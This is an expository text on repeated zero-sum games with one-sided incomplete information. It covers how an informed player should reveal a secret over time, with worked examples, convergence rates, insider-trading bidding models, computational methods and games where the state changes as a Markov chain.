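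Player 2 can even record the expected payoff from the mixed action just used, rather than the payoff from the column that was drawn. The proof still works, and player 2's strategy now depends only on player 1's rows. This kind of independence matters in *Sequence of opponents and reduced strategies* (2000), which compares an informed player who faces one long-lived uninformed opponent with one who faces a series of short-lived ones. The informed player does at least as well against the series, and strictly better in some games, but the two cases are equivalent if the long-lived opponent has an optimal strategy that does not depend on that opponent's own moves.

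Player 2's ability to hold payoffs down in every state at once is also useful outside zero-sum games. In Pei's account of repeated games where the players' interests are not opposed, it serves as a threat. If the informed player departs from expected play, the uninformed player can punish them without knowing the state.

Approachability also underlies no-regret learning, in which a decision-maker tries to do nearly as well in the long run as the best single action would have done. Renault proves that this is possible by tracking regret for each pair of actions and setting every target to zero. The regret for a pair is what the decision-maker would have gained by playing the second action whenever they played the first.

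### The dual game

Kohlberg's strategy is designed for the long run. When the number of stages is fixed or later payoffs count for less, player 2 can find an exactly optimal strategy through the dual game, which De Meyer introduced in 1996. In this game, player 1 chooses the state instead of chance, but z_k is subtracted from the payoff if the state is k. A strategy that keeps the dual game's payoff at or below zero therefore keeps the original payoff in each state k at or below z_k, so the numbers z_k serve as targets. For n stages, player 2 takes the targets from a line that touches v_n, instead of cav u, at the prior. After each stage, player 2 subtracts that stage's expected payoff in each state from the state's total target and spreads the remainder over the stages left, as Laraki and Sorin explain more formally. Suppose that ten stages of Game B remain and both targets are 0.3 per stage,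 a total of 3 for each state. If player 2 plays each column with probability 1/2 and player 1 plays Top, the expected payoff is 1/2 in state a and 0 in state b. With nine stages left, the targets per stage become 2.5/9, about 0.28, and 3/9, about 0.33. The update uses only player 1's row and player 2's own mixed action, so player 2 never needs a posterior. A similar update works for discounted payoffs.

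## How much is lost when the number of stages is fixed or later payoffs are discounted?

Early gains count in a ten-stage game, although they do not affect the long-run average, and player 1 can use the secret freely at the last stage. A short game can therefore be worth more to player 1 than cav u(p). Repeating the one-stage optimal strategy can still fail, even with only two stages.

### One stage at a time

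At each stage, player 1's mixed actions earn a payoff and also move the posterior. After row i, the players face a game with one stage fewer, and its prior is the posterior q_i. The value of the n-stage game therefore satisfies

n v_n(p) = max over x of [ min over j of Σ p(k) x_k(i) M_k(i, j) + (n − 1) Σ x̄(i) v_{n−1}(q_i) ].

The first sum runs over states k and rows i, and the second runs over rows only. As before, x_k(i) is the probability of row i in state k, and x̄(i) is its overall probability. The minimum over columns applies only to the first term, because player 2's choice of column does not affect the posterior.

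Player 1 chooses x to balance the two terms. Using the secret can raise the first term, but it also spreads out the posteriors, which can only lower the second term because v_{n−1} is concave. Working backwards from the last stage gives player 1 an optimal strategy. Player 2 doesn't know the posterior, so finding an optimal strategy for player 2 requires the dual game.

### Why longer games are worth less per stage

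The value v_n(p) always lies between cav u(p) and v_1(p). Player 1 can guarantee at least cav u(p) with a draw-once strategy, and player 2 can hold the payoff to at most v_1(p) by repeating a one-stage optimal action. The value never rises as n grows, and De Meyer (1993) describes it as decreasing to cav u(p).

We can prove this from the formula:

1. Suppose that v_n is nowhere above v_{n−1}. (For n = 1 there is nothing to suppose, because the second term has weight zero.)
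2. In the game with n + 1 stages, the part after the first row is worth n v_n(q_i). Split this into (n − 1) v_n(q_i) and one extra v_n(q_i).
3. The first piece is at most (n − 1) v_{n−1}(q_i). Together with the first-stage payoff, it can't exceed n v_n(p), by the formula for n stages.
4. The extra piece averages at most v_n(p), because v_n is concave and the posteriors average to the prior.
5. The total is therefore at most (n + 1) v_n(p), so v_{n+1}(p) is at most v_n(p).

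The monotone pattern depends on both players seeing the actions. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, cites examples by Lehrer and Yariv in which players see only signals about the actions and the n-stage values are not monotone.

### Game B with two stages

When Game B is played once at prior p, its value is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Player 1 can guarantee this much by playing the matching row (Top in state a, Bottom in state b), and player 2 can hold player 1 to p by playing Left or to 1 − p by playing Right.

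Now let the game have two stages and prior 1/2, and let x_a and x_b be the probabilities of Top at the first stage.

- The first stage secures the smaller of x_a/2 and (1 − x_b)/2.
- If Top comes up, the second stage is worth the smaller of the two posteriors. Weighted by the probability of Top, this is the smaller of x_a/2 and x_b/2.
- In the same way, Bottom contributes the smaller of (1 − x_a)/2 and (1 − x_b)/2.

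The two second-stage contributions add up to (1 − |x_a − x_b|)/2. Let w = x_a − x_b. For a given w, player 1 secures the most at the first stage by treating the states symmetrically, which guarantees 1/4 + w/4. When w ≥ 0, the second stage is worth 1/2 − w/2, so the total is 3/4 − w/4. Increasing w lowers the second-stage payoff by twice as much as it raises the first-stage payoff, and a negative w lowers both. Player 1 should therefore reveal nothing at the first stage, playing each row with probability 1/2 in both states, and use the information fully at the second. The total is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so the average per stage is v_2(1/2) = 3/8.

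Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same amount by playing each column with probability 1/2 at the first stage, then playing Left at the second stage with probability 1/4 if player 1 played Top and 3/4 if player 1 played Bottom. In state a, player 1 earns only from Top against Left. Playing Top twice earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and playing Bottom and then Top earns 0 + 3/4 = 3/4. By symmetry, player 1 can get no more than 3/4 in state b.

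When player 1 plays optimally, the first row gives player 2 no information, but player 2 must still respond to it. If player 2 ignored it, player 1 could average 1/2, as in the long game.

The table shows what player 1 secures with different strategies, assuming that player 2 knows the strategy and replies as well as possible.

| Player 1's strategy | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
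| Repeat the one-stage optimum | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ignore the secret at both stages | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Play the matching row with probability 3/4, redrawn | 3/8 | 3/16 | 9/32 |
| Ignore the secret, then play the matching row | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The third line is the best i.i.d. strategy that treats the states symmetrically. If player 1 plays the matching row with probability s at both stages, the first stage secures s/2 and the second s(1 − s), and the total is highest at s = 3/4. Even this strategy falls well short of 3/8, because player 1 must play the same way at both stages and so can't hold back the private information until the last one.

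### A few more stages

The same recursion, worked out by hand, gives these results for Game B at prior 1/2:

| Stages | Value per stage | Repeating the one-stage optimum | Optimal chance of the matching row at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | anything from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.125 | 4/7 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.1 | 1/2 |

Player 1 should favour the matching row slightly when four stages remain, but not when five remain. The informed subjects in Jacquemet and Koessler's five-stage games earned 0.265 on this scale, less than the 0.307 they could have secured.

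The other two games reach their long-run values within two stages. In Game A, v_1 and cav u are both 0, so the value is 0 at every length. In Game C at prior 1/2, a gap of w adds 2w to player 1's payoff at the first of two stages and subtracts 2w at the second, so the total is 2 whatever player 1 reveals. The average is 1, which is already cav u(1/2), so the value stays at 1 for every longer game. Repeating the one-stage optimum is therefore optimal for player 1 in Game C with two stages, but with three stages it secures an average of only 2/3.

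### Discounting

With a discount rate λ, the formula becomes

v_λ(p) = max over x of [ λ min over j of Σ p(k) x_k(i) M_k(i, j) + (1 − λ) Σ x̄(i) v_λ(q_i) ].

The same function appears on both sides because the game remaining after each stage is the same endless game, starting from the posterior. Greater patience has a similar effect to adding stages. Shaiderman credits Sorin with proving that the discounted value falls as the players become more patient, and states that the gap between this value and cav u is of order √λ in the worst case.

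The limit on the posterior's total squared movement explains this rate. With n equally weighted stages, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gave a bound proportional to 1/√n. With the discounted weights λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), that factor becomes √(λ/(2 − λ)). A discount rate of 0.01 therefore gives the same bound as a game of 199 equally weighted stages.

If the players are impatient enough that the first stage carries at least two-thirds of the total weight (λ ≥ 2/3), player 1 can do no better in Game B than repeat the one-stage optimum. Suppose that, at prior 1/2, player 1 plays the matching row with probability s at the first stage. That stage contributes λs/2. The smaller posterior is then 1 − s, so the rest of the game contributes at most (1 − λ)(1 − s). When λ is at least 2/3, the sum is largest at s = 1, and the value is λ/2, which player 1 secures by repeating the matching row. When λ is below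 1/2, repeating the one-stage optimum is worse than ignoring the secret.

Shaiderman also studies games in which the state changes according to a Markov chain, and the effect of the starting state fades over time. In these games the gap shrinks faster than λ^α for every α below 1, whereas the general bound for a fixed state is of order λ^(1/2).

### How fast the extra value disappears

For a fixed number of stages n, the gap between v_n(p) and cav u(p) is at most a constant divided by √n, by the earlier budget argument. The classical bound is M√(d − 1)/√n, where d is the number of states and M is the largest payoff in absolute size. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, replaced √(d − 1) with √(2 ln d), which is much smaller when there are many states. With a thousand states, the classical bound guarantees a gap below a tenth of M after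 about 100,000 stages, while Neyman's bound guarantees it after about 1,400.

The improvement comes from measuring learning by information instead of squared distance. The expected movement of the posterior at a stage is at most the square root of twice the information that the row reveals, and all the rows together reveal at most the initial uncertainty about the state, which is no more than ln d. Neyman also shows that no bound of this kind can be tighter by more than a constant factor. The proof combines many copies of a two-state game, each with its own hidden state, and lets player 1 choose at every stage which copy counts.

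#### A game that reaches the worst-case rate

The two-state game in that proof is an example by Shmuel Zamir from 1971. Sandomirskiy (2016), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, gives its payoffs:

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

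The average game has value 0 at every prior, because player 1 can guarantee 0 by playing each row with probability 1/2, and player 2 can do so by playing Left with probability (2 − p)/4. So cav u is also 0, and anything player 1 gains comes from private information.

At prior 1/2, the one-stage optimal strategy is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b, which secures 1/2. Repeating it reveals the state to player 2, and player 1 then loses 1 per stage in state a and 2 in state b, an average of 1.5, whereas player 1 would have lost nothing by ignoring the state.

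Player 1 does better by revealing the state gradually. When the posterior is p, player 1 can choose a step δ and play Top with probability (1 + δ/p)/2 in state a and (1 − δ/(1 − p))/2 in state b. Each row then comes up half the time, the posterior moves up or down by δ, and player 1's expected payoff equals this distance, δ, against either column.

Player 1 can do this over an odd number of stages, starting from prior 1/2, by drawing a list of fair coin tosses before play begins, one for each stage. In state a, player 1 redraws the list until it has more heads than tails, and in state b until it has more tails. Player 1 then plays Top for each head and Bottom for each tail. To player 2, the rows look like fair tosses, and the posterior probability of state a is the chance that heads will be in the majority at the end. This strategy secures a total of 3/4 over three stages and about 4.02 over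 101 stages, or about 0.04 per stage.

No strategy can do noticeably better in a long game. Mertens and Zamir proved in *The normal distribution and repeated games* that √n v_n(p) approaches the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a fraction p of the area to its left. At p = 1/2 this is the peak, about 0.399, so player 1's total grows like 0.399√n. The limit on squared movement alone gives only an upper bound of 0.5√n.

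The bell curve seems to come from the coin tosses, since the number of heads in a long list is approximately normal. *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* uses the dual game to derive the density from the central limit theorem. In every game with two states, two rows and two columns, the term of order 1/√n is a scaled normal density of this kind times a factor that may be zero.

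#### Why Game B gets there sooner

In Game B at prior 1/2, the factor is zero. The function u(p) = p(1 − p) is curved, so a movement of the posterior lowers what player 1 can expect at every later stage. Let δ be the typical (root-mean-square) size of a step, and suppose that N stages follow. The step gains at most δ now and costs Nδ² later, so the net gain is at most 1/(4N). The last stage can add at most 1/2. Player 1's total over n stages can therefore exceed n/4 by at most

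1/2 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))/4.

This total grows only logarithmically in n. After 100 stages it is 1.79, or about 0.018 per stage, compared with 0.05 under the general bound. In Zamir's game u is flat, so moving the posterior causes no loss until it reaches 0 or 1.

### Trading on inside information

Games in which the average game is worth 0 can model financial trading. In a model by De Meyer and Saley, an insider (player 1) and an ordinary trader (player 2) trade a share that is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Only the insider knows its value. In each round both name a price, and the higher bidder buys one share from the other at the price they bid. If neither knew the share's value, the game would be symmetric and worth 0. The insider's average gain per round goes to zero in the long run, so the interesting quantity is the total gain.

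Sandomirskaia and Domansky solve the one-round game in *Solution for One-Stage Bidding Game with Incomplete Information*. If the traders may bid any amount, the game is worth p(1 − p) to the insider. The insider bids 0 if the share is worthless, and otherwise bids a random amount between 0 and 1 − (1 − p)².

At p = 1/2, the insider secures 1/4 this way, but a single positive bid reveals that the share is valuable. If the insider repeats the strategy, the ordinary trader can bid 3/4, the top of the insider's range, from the second round on. The ordinary trader then buys a share worth 1 for 3/4 each time, so the insider loses 1/4 per round when the share is valuable and 1/8 per round on average.

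When bids can take any value, the total gain of an insider who plays well over n rounds grows like √n, as in Zamir's game. The insider can profit by changing the bid by a tiny amount while revealing very little. Prices move randomly because the insider needs to hide information, and De Meyer and Saley showed that they approach a Brownian motion, the random movement that financial models often take as given.

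#### What a minimum price step changes

Real markets have a smallest currency unit. If bids must be multiples of 1/m, the insider's total gain stays bounded however many rounds there are. Domansky and Kreps report in *Bidding Games with Several Risky Assets and Random Walks* that at p = k/m the gain approaches k(m − k)/(2m) as the number of rounds grows.

In the insider's fastest optimal strategy for the endless game, the posterior moves up or down by one price step in each round, with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1. With price steps of 1/m and a starting probability p = k/m, the insider gains 1/(2m) per round for k(m − k) rounds on average. If p = 1/2, steps of 0.1 give the insider 0.05 per round for an average of 25 rounds, an expected total of 1.25. Steps of 0.01 give 0.005 per round for an average of 2,500 rounds, an expected total of 12.5.

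The budget of p(1 − p) for squared movement gives the same duration. Each round uses 1/m², so the budget lasts p(1 − p)m² = k(m − k) rounds. With arbitrary bids, the insider can take smaller steps in a longer game and make the budget last for all the rounds.

In the endless game, the ordinary trader's optimal strategy starts with a bid equal to the share's expected value, rounded down to a permitted price. After that, the trader raises the bid by one step if the insider has just bid more, lowers it by one step if the insider has just bid less, and otherwise keeps it. The trader doesn't need to compute a posterior or remember anything before the last round.

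Games of fixed length are harder to solve. When Sandomirskaia and Domansky wrote, solutions for several rounds were known only if the two possible share values were at most three price steps apart.

#### Bounded or growing?

Sandomirskiy found a test that covers both kinds of behaviour in games where the average game has value 0 at every prior. The test is based on how player 2's optimal mixed action in the average game varies with the prior.

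- If player 2 can manage with finitely many different mixed actions, player 1's total gain stays bounded. The bound is the number of those actions times the largest difference between two states' payoffs for the same row and column.
- If the players have finitely many actions and, along some line segment of priors, player 2's optimal mixed action is unique and takes infinitely many values, the total gain grows like √n.

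In the market with a minimum price step, the ordinary trader can bid the permitted price at or just below the expected value, so m different bids are enough. The bound is then m, well above the true limit of m/8 at p = 1/2 for even m. In Zamir's game, player 2's optimal probability of Left is (2 − p)/4, which changes whenever p does.

This is because player 1 gains from a small movement of the posterior only if player 2's action is not optimal for the new posterior. If one action of player 2 is optimal over a whole region of priors, player 1 gains nothing by moving the posterior within that region. To profit, player 1 must move it across the region's border, which reveals a fixed amount of the secret.

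### Computing the values and strategies

The recursion requires the function v_{n−1} at every possible posterior. For a fixed number of stages, linear programming avoids this by finding a whole strategy at once.

A standard linear program for such a game grows with the number of possible histories. Li and Shamma made it smaller by dropping player 2's past actions, which neither player needs to remember. With two rows and three columns, the players then need to distinguish only 4 histories before the third stage instead of 36. The smaller program's size is proportional to the number of states and to player 2's number of actions, but it still grows exponentially with the number of stages. With two rows, twenty stages produce about a million possible sequences of rows.

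Their example is a network with two channels, one with capacity 3 and the other with capacity 1. Each channel is equally likely to be the better one, and only the network knows which it is. At each stage the network uses one channel, while an attacker blocks a channel at a cost of 1 or watches for free. The network's payoff is the amount of data it gets through plus the attacker's cost.

Over three stages, the network can secure a total of 6.57, or 2.19 per stage. The programs are small, with 35 variables and 65 constraints for the network and 23 variables and 44 constraints for the attacker. In 5,000 simulated games where both players used their optimal strategies, the average total was 6.58.

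One simpler strategy is for the network to repeat the one-stage optimum, which is to use the better channel. This secures 2.5 in the first stage, but the attacker blocks that channel from the second stage on, so the three-stage total is 2.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5. Another is to ignore the secret, which secures 2 per stage, or 6 in total. The long-run value is also 2 per stage.

At the first stage, the network's optimal strategy is to use the better channel with probability about 0.64. At the second stage, the probability falls to 0.56 if the network used the better channel at the first, and rises to 0.8 if it didn't. At the last stage, the network always uses the better channel unless it has already done so twice. In that case it uses the better channel with probability only 0.4, because the attacker is now more suspicious.

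For discounted payoffs, Li and Shamma cut the game off after N stages. Each additional stage multiplies the worst-case error in the value by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.7, four stages are enough and give the network a value of about 2.24. The network could get almost exactly this much by using the better channel once and then playing as if everyone knew the state, which secures 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 2.25. With more patient players, at λ = 0.01, the stages after the cut-off keep more than 1 per cent of the weight until N reaches 459, which is far too many for a program that grows exponentially with N.

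#### Looking one stage ahead

Player 1 can avoid the exponential growth by using a good strategy instead of an optimal one. At each stage, player 1 replaces v_{n−1} with u in the recursion, which amounts to planning as if player 1 would ignore the secret at every later stage. Player 1 uses the planned mixed action for one stage, then plans again from the new posterior. Each plan requires one linear program, whose size does not depend on how many stages remain.

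This method always secures at least as much as ignoring the secret, since player 1 could choose to ignore it at every step. In the two-stage Game B, player 1 plays the matching row with probability 3/4 at the first stage and for certain at the second. This secures 5/16, more than the best symmetric i.i.d. strategy (9/32) but less than the optimum (3/8). Player 1 uses the secret too early because the method's plan leaves out the gain from using the secret at the end. The mistake is smaller in a longer game. With 101 stages to go, player 1 plays the matching row with probability 0.5025.

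#### The endless game

The long-run value is cav u(p), which does not depend on the number of stages. In 2008, Gilpin and Sandholm gave what they described as the first algorithm for computing it. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds the value to within ε. It lays a grid of spacing ε over the possible priors, solves the average game at each grid point by linear programming, and then uses a final linear program to find the best way to split the actual prior among the grid points.

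In Game C, a grid with spacing 1/4 is exact because it includes both peaks of u. In general the method is only approximate, and linear programs with rational data cannot always avoid some error. In an example from Aumann and Maschler, player 1's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities, which no such program can produce.

The number of states is the main obstacle. With a spacing of 0.01, two states require 101 grid points, but five require about 4.6 million.

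#### Games in continuous time

Some newer work deals with players who move through space, such as a drone that knows its landing site and a pursuer that does not. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, study games of this kind with linear equations of motion and quadratic costs. They split the informed player's problem into choosing how the posterior should move (signalling) and choosing how to steer (control).

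For any fixed signalling plan, a standard backward calculation from control theory gives the best steering exactly. The solver then adjusts the plan by gradient descent and repeats the calculation. At each moment, the informed player needs to randomise among at most as many actions as there are possible payoff functions. This keeps the tree of possible posteriors manageable even though the players can steer in infinitely many ways.

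In a test game with ten time steps, where eight numbers describe the players' positions and speeds, the solver finds a new strategy about ten times a second, fast enough for a drone to replan after a disturbance pushes it off course. The tree still grows exponentially with the number of time steps, reaching 1,024 end points after ten steps when there are two possible targets.

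## When does repeating the one-stage strategy still work?

Repeating one mixed action takes less effort than keeping a draw, tracking a posterior or running an account for every state, and in some games it is enough. We can see which features of the standard model make stage-by-stage play fail by changing them one at a time.

### When revealing the state costs nothing

In Game A, player 1 can reveal the state at every stage without losing anything. Player 2 can repeat any mixed action because no payoff in the game is above 0. Both v_1(p) and cav u(p) are 0 at every prior.

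Playing i.i.d. is enough for player 2 in the long run exactly when v_1(p) = cav u(p), because v_1(p) is the best guarantee such play gives. The game then has the same value at every length, since v_n(p) always lies between cav u(p) and v_1(p).

Player 1 can secure u(p) by ignoring the state, so ignoring it is optimal in the long run exactly when u(p) = cav u(p). With two states, every i.i.d. strategy that uses the state eventually reveals it, so such a strategy can be optimal in the long run only if the average of the two matrices' values, weighted by p, equals cav u(p), as in Game A.

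At prior 1/2, the three games give three different answers:

| | u | cav u | v_1 | Is i.i.d. play enough for player 1? | For player 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | Yes, using the state | Yes |
| Game B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Yes, ignoring the state | No |
| Game C | 0 | 1 | 2 | No | No |

Whether repeating the one-stage strategy works can depend on the prior. If state a has probability 0.2 in Game C, then u, cav u and v_1 are all 0.8. Player 1 can play optimally by always choosing Bottom, and player 2 by always choosing Left.

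Even then, player 1 has to pick the right one-stage optimal strategy. At this prior, playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b also secures 0.8 in a single stage, because the expected payoffs are 0.8 against Left, 3.2 against Middle and 2 against Right. But repeating this strategy reveals the state, so player 1 gets 0 from the second stage on.

#### A second game with the same state

The tests apply to everything that depends on the secret, so a player 1 who can ignore the state in one game may not be able to when another game is played alongside it. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) considers two games with perfectly correlated states. The informed player should reveal nothing in the first, but the best strategy in the second moves the opponent's belief from 1/2 to 1/4 or 3/4, which also moves the opponent's belief in the first game.

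Games B and C form such a pair. Suppose the players play both at every stage, with the same state in each, and add the payoffs. Separately, the games are worth 1/4 and 1 in the long run, a total of 20/16. But player 1 secures 1 in Game C by moving the posterior to 1/4 or 3/4, where Game B is worth only 3/16. The sum of the two u functions is highest at exactly these posteriors, so the pair is worth 19/16, and the leak reduces player 1's payoff by 1/16 per stage.

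### When the informed player moves first

In the standard model, player 1 can profit from the secret at the first stage because player 2 has to choose a column before seeing the row. Suppose instead that player 2 sees the row before replying at every stage. Jean-Pierre Ponssard and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1973 that the value of such a game does not depend on the number of stages.

Here u(q) is the value of the average game with this order of moves, max over i of min over j of Σ q(k) M_k(i, j).

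1. After seeing row i, player 2 has a posterior q_i that already takes this row into account. By playing the best column for q_i, player 2 holds the expected payoff to u(q_i) or less.
2. The posteriors average to the prior, so the expected payoff at any stage is at most cav u(p).
3. Player 1 can secure cav u(p) with a draw-once strategy, just as before.

So v_n(p) equals cav u(p) for every n, including n = 1. In the simultaneous game, the upper bound has an extra term for the movement of the posterior. That term disappears here because player 2 can act on the new evidence within the same stage.

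Player 2's one-stage optimal strategy is now a rule that assigns a mixed action to each row. Player 2 can repeat it because player 1 gets at most v_1(p) per stage, which equals cav u(p), even by picking the best row for the true state. Player 2 has to respond to the current row but can ignore all earlier ones.

In Game C at prior 1/2, for example, player 2 can use the following rule:

- After Top, play Middle or Right with probability 1/2 each.
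- After Bottom, play Left or Right with probability 1/2 each.

The expected payoff is then 1 for both rows in both states. For Top, it is (0 + 2)/2 in state a and (4 − 2)/2 in state b. For Bottom, the two calculations are swapped.

The change in the order of moves makes stage-by-stage play sufficient for Player 2 but not for Player 1. If Player 1 draws a new row at every stage with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the draws still reveal the state eventually, so Player 1 has to keep the row drawn at the first stage.

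It also matters who moves first. If player 2 chooses a column and player 1 replies, Game C is worth 2 when played once, because player 1 can respond to Right with the matching row. In the long run it is still worth only 1, because those replies reveal the state to player 2.

### When the uninformed player cannot watch

Suppose that player 2 never sees the rows or the payoffs. Then player 2's column probabilities at each stage must be the same in both states. The inequality for the one-stage optimum relied on this condition, so it now holds at every stage. Player 1 can therefore secure v_1(p) forever by repeating the one-stage optimum, and player 2 can hold player 1 to v_1(p) by repeating their own one-stage optimum. At prior 1/2, Game B is worth 1/2 and Game C is worth 2, however long they last.

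At the opposite extreme, player 2 sees the payoffs as well as the rows. In Game B, a payoff of 1 after Left means that the state is a, and a payoff of 1 after Right means that it is b. Once player 2 knows the state, they can hold player 1 to 0 from then on. Player 1 can therefore earn at most 1 in total, and the long-run value falls from 1/4 to 0. In the long run, repeating the one-stage optimum is no worse than any other strategy, but only because none can guarantee an average payoff above 0.

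#### Partial observation

In the general model in Renault's encyclopedia article, each player receives a signal after every stage, with probabilities that may depend on the state and on both actions. Player 1 then reveals information through the signals player 2 receives, not through the rows themselves. Renault notes in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* that Aumann and Maschler defined a non-revealing strategy in this setting as one that leaves player 2's belief about the state unchanged. Such a strategy may depend on the state, as long as player 2's signals have the same probabilities in every state.

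The three-state version of Game B, which adds the row Out for state c, shows how much this can be worth. When player 2 sees every row, the long-run value is 1/2, and the one-stage optimum secures 2/3 only at the first stage.

Now suppose that player 2 sees only whether player 1 played Out. Top and Bottom look alike to player 2, who therefore never learns whether the state is a or b, so player 1 can keep playing the matching row. This secures 2/3 at every stage. Player 2 does learn when the state is c, but this doesn't lower player 1's payoff.

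Blurred observation is much less useful to player 1. Suppose player 2 in the two-state Game B receives a report of each row player 1 plays, and each report is correct 60 per cent of the time. If player 1 repeats the matching row, the frequencies of the reports still differ between the two states. By the earlier bound, player 2's chance of misjudging the state is below 1 per cent after 192 stages, and player 1 again secures 0 in the long run.

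With only two rows, the reports have the same probabilities in both states only if player 1 plays each row with the same probability in both states. Player 1 can therefore still conceal the state only by ignoring it, and the long-run value stays at 1/4. The noise only slows player 2's learning. Each time player 1 uses the secret, the posterior moves a fifth as far as it would with perfect reports, so the upper bound on player 1's extra gain over n stages is five times as large, but it still shrinks like 1/√n.

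Player 2 can also learn the state by seeing player 1's row only occasionally. Suppose player 2 sees the row only after playing Left. If player 1 repeats the matching row, player 2 learns the state the first time they play Left. Player 2 may lose 1 at that stage, but this doesn't affect the long-run average.

### When the state keeps changing

Repeating the one-stage optimal strategy still works if chance draws a new state before every stage, instead of only once, and tells only player 1. The probabilities p are the same for every draw. Past rows are evidence only about past states, which no longer affect payoffs, so player 2 starts every stage with the belief p. Player 1 can therefore secure v_1(p) by playing the one-stage optimum each time, and player 2 can hold player 1 to the same amount by repeating a one-stage optimal action. Renault uses this as the simplest example of a Markov chain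 game, in which the state changes over time with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Information about the state goes out of date gradually when the state is neither fixed nor drawn afresh at each stage. Suppose there are two states and each stays the same from one stage to the next with probability 2/3. If player 2 knows the current state, they assign probability 2/3 to the same state at the next stage and 5/9 at the stage after that. After five stages without further evidence, this probability is within 0.0021 of 1/2.

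Renault's proof that this game has a long-run value uses the fact that player 2's knowledge of the state fades. Player 1 plays an optimal strategy for a long block of stages, ignores the state for a few stages until player 2's knowledge is out of date, and then starts another block. The stages in which player 1 ignores the state are a negligible share of the total. Player 2 can play in blocks too, as in the standard model. As a result, the long-run value does not depend on the prior.

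Player 1 needs the state to change unpredictably. If it alternates strictly between a and b, player 2 can work out every later state after learning it once. Grouping the stages in pairs turns this into a game with a fixed state.

Some chains combine both kinds of information. In an example from Renault, a state that starts at a or b keeps switching between the two, while a state that starts at c stays there. Player 1 has to guard the lasting secret of whether the state is c, as in the standard model, but can use the information about whether it is a or b again and again, with pauses. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (Renault, 2008) later extended the existence result to games where player 1's actions also influence how the state changes and player 2 sees only signals.

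#### Game B with a changing state

Let the state in Game B stay the same with probability s, and let the two states be equally likely at the start. By symmetry, we need only consider s from 1/2 to 1.

If player 1 repeats the matching row, player 2 always knows the previous state and guards against it. Player 1 then earns 1 only when the state has just changed, so the long-run average is 1 − s. Ignoring the state guarantees 1/4, as before. Both strategies give 1/4 at s = 3/4, but player 1 can do better than either.

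Renault could prove that Markov chain games have a value but not calculate it, even in a very simple example. In *On a Markov Game with One-Sided Information*, published in 2010, Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille found the value of the changing Game B for a range of s. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, report that for s between 1/2 and 2/3 it is

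s/(4s − 1).

The value is 1/2 at s = 1/2, where chance in effect redraws the state each time. At s = 2/3 it is 2/5, but repeating the matching row secures only 1/3. Even at s = 0.51, the repeated strategy falls slightly short, securing 0.49 when the value is 0.4904. So repeating the one-stage optimal strategy is exactly optimal only when the past carries no information, but it is nearly optimal when the past carries very little.

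The strategy of Hörner and colleagues depends on player 2's current belief. Let θ be the probability that player 2 assigns to the more likely state.

- If the true state is the less likely one, player 1 plays the matching row.
- If the true state is the likelier one, player 1 plays the matching row with probability (1 − θ)/θ, and otherwise the other row.

From player 2's point of view, the chance that the likelier state holds and player 1 matches it is θ × (1 − θ)/θ = 1 − θ. The chance that the less likely state holds and player 1 matches it is also 1 − θ. Both columns therefore give player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − θ, the one-stage value at this belief.

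Player 1 still plays a one-stage optimal strategy at every stage, but a different one each time, calculated from player 2's latest belief. When θ is above 1/2, there are many one-stage optimal strategies, including always playing the row that matches the state. The strategy used here plays the more likely state's row as rarely as a one-stage optimal strategy can, so it reveals the least about the state.

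Suppose s = 0.6 and player 2 has just learned that the state was a. Player 2 then believes that the current state is a with probability 0.6. Player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3 in state a and always plays Bottom in state b. If player 1 plays Top, player 2 again learns that the state was a. If player 1 plays Bottom, the belief in a falls to 1/3, and the possible change of state then raises it to about 0.47. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.4 at the first of these stages and about 0.47 at the stage after Bottom. The long-run average is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

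#### Why the formula is right up to 2/3

Player 2 can hold player 1 to s/(4s − 1) by remembering only the last row player 1 played. After Top, player 2 plays Left with probability (2s − 1)/(4s − 1) and Right with probability 2s/(4s − 1). After Bottom, player 2 swaps the two probabilities.

Player 1 is better off when the last row does not match the current state, because player 2 is then guarding against the wrong state. We give this situation a bonus of 1/(4s − 1) to reflect its value in later stages. Player 1's stage payoff plus the expected change in the bonus is then as follows.

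| | Play the matching row | Play the other row |
|---|---|---|
| Last row matches the state | s/(4s − 1) | s/(4s − 1) |
| Last row does not match the state | s/(4s − 1) | −(1 − s)/(4s − 1) |

For example, if the last row matches the state and player 1 matches it again, player 1 earns (2s − 1)/(4s − 1) now. The state then changes with probability 1 − s, which adds an expected bonus of (1 − s)/(4s − 1). No entry in the table is above s/(4s − 1), and the bonus is bounded, so player 1's long-run average cannot exceed s/(4s − 1).

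When s is at most 2/3, the last row always matches the more likely state. Player 1's strategy then uses only moves worth exactly s/(4s − 1), so it earns this amount against player 2's rule. It earns the same against every other strategy of player 2, because both columns always give the same expected payoff and player 2's choice of column does not affect what player 1 reveals. So player 1 also secures s/(4s − 1).

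#### Beyond 2/3

When the state is more persistent, one surprising row may not change which state player 2 thinks is more likely. At s = 0.7, if player 2 has just learned that the state was a and then sees Bottom, player 2 still assigns a probability of about 0.53 to state a at the next stage. Player 2 therefore has to remember more than the last row.

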